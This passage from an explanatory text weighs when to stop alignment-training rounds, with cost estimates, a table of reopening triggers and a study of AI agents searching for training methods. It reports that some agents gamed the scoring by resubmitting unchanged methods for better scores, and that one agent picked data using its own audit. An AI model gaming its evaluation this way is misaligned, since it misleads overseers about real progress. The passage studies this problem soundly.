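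However, the possibility of a disaster doesn't show that another ordinary round would help prevent it. A failure that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear about four times in 20,000 comparisons, and the judges might overlook it. The developer would have to search for such failures and build training data around them. A filter might do more for the same money. If a $40,000 filter stopped nine out of ten leaks, it would be worth $90,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for the round. Nobody can measure a 2 per cent yearly risk precisely, so without better evidence a developer could justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough disaster.

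The argument for bounded effort relies on gains measured with existing prompts, judges and tests, which may not cover the failures that matter. Later training can also undo those gains. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements in their models survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, a developer may have to repeat the alignment phase after each new stage of training.

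The arguments for stopping are therefore strongest against more rounds of the same kind, while the strongest reason to continue is to search for new failures. A developer can accept both by limiting each round and continuing to test the model after training stops.

### Bounded rounds in a continuing programme

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early version of such a programme. The developers updated their reward models and language models about once a week, then had paid workers talk to the new models to produce fresh comparisons. A weekly schedule keeps the data current, but it starts a new round even when there is no good reason for one.

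The alternative is to stop after each round and write down what would reopen the work. The retailer's list might look like this.

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| The assistant is about to get access to payment details | Withhold access until it passes new limit tests |
| Somebody confirms that it disclosed an address | Block the cause and search for similar failures |
| Refund accuracy is below 94 per cent two months running | Check whether the rules or the customers' questions have changed |
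| The shop opens in another country | Repeat the limit tests with messages from customers there |
| The supplier replaces or retrains the underlying model | Repeat the full release test |
| Comparisons or training become much cheaper | Recalculate whether another round would pay |

A trigger should reopen the decision without automatically starting more training. If the refund rules changed last month, updating the document the assistant consults may solve the problem in an afternoon. If the retailer chooses another round, that round needs its own stopping criterion and budget.

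Triggers based on regular measurements need protection against false alarms. Suppose the assistant's true refund accuracy is 95.5 per cent and the retailer checks 1,000 answers a month. The measured figure will fall below 94 per cent in about 1 per cent of months, so a rule triggered by a single month below 94 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year. Requiring two such months in a row cuts this to about 0.1 per cent. If true accuracy falls to 93 per cent, the first two monthly figures will both be below 94 per cent about 80 per cent of the time.

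At $5 an answer, the ongoing monthly checks would add $60,000 a year, more than the cost of a round of training. The retailer could check every three months instead for $20,000 a year, but it would notice problems later.

### When research becomes cheaper

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could take over much of the work in a round. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts, and gave each to a team of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. In each attempt, an agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The score combined three to five tests, and a method got no credit unless it improved all of them. Each search had its own exit condition, ending after 48 hours or when the results levelled off.

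For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a test they had never seen. On the seven failures for which human researchers also submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $128 for that time, not counting GPU time. A researcher who used all eight hours allowed would cost $1,200. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates the agents' advantage.

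In a separate trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on around 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace a full programme, because the early version had already received some alignment training, the audit covered only the ten failures, and the agent had used that same audit to choose its data.

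Staff time and labels make up $122,000 of the invented bill. If agents like these could replace all of it, which is optimistic, a 48-hour search by five agents would cost $960 instead. The total would fall from $153,000 to about $32,000, more than three-quarters of it for evaluation. At that price, much smaller gains would justify another round.

But a cheaper search needs stricter evaluation. If 150 methods are equally good, the highest score will overstate the winner's quality by about 2.6 standard errors. Some agents exploited this noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. The rules could also miss side effects. They rejected a method for reducing general ability only if its whole confidence interval lay below the original model's, so a real loss that was too small to prove would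 pass.

The agents also can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure. New and rare failures are the main reason for keeping the work open, so the agents help least where the case for continuing is strongest. Failures that appear only after days of independent work would still be expensive to fix, because each attempt could require many long runs. Chen and colleagues suggest developing a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, so that the agents could start working on it sooner.
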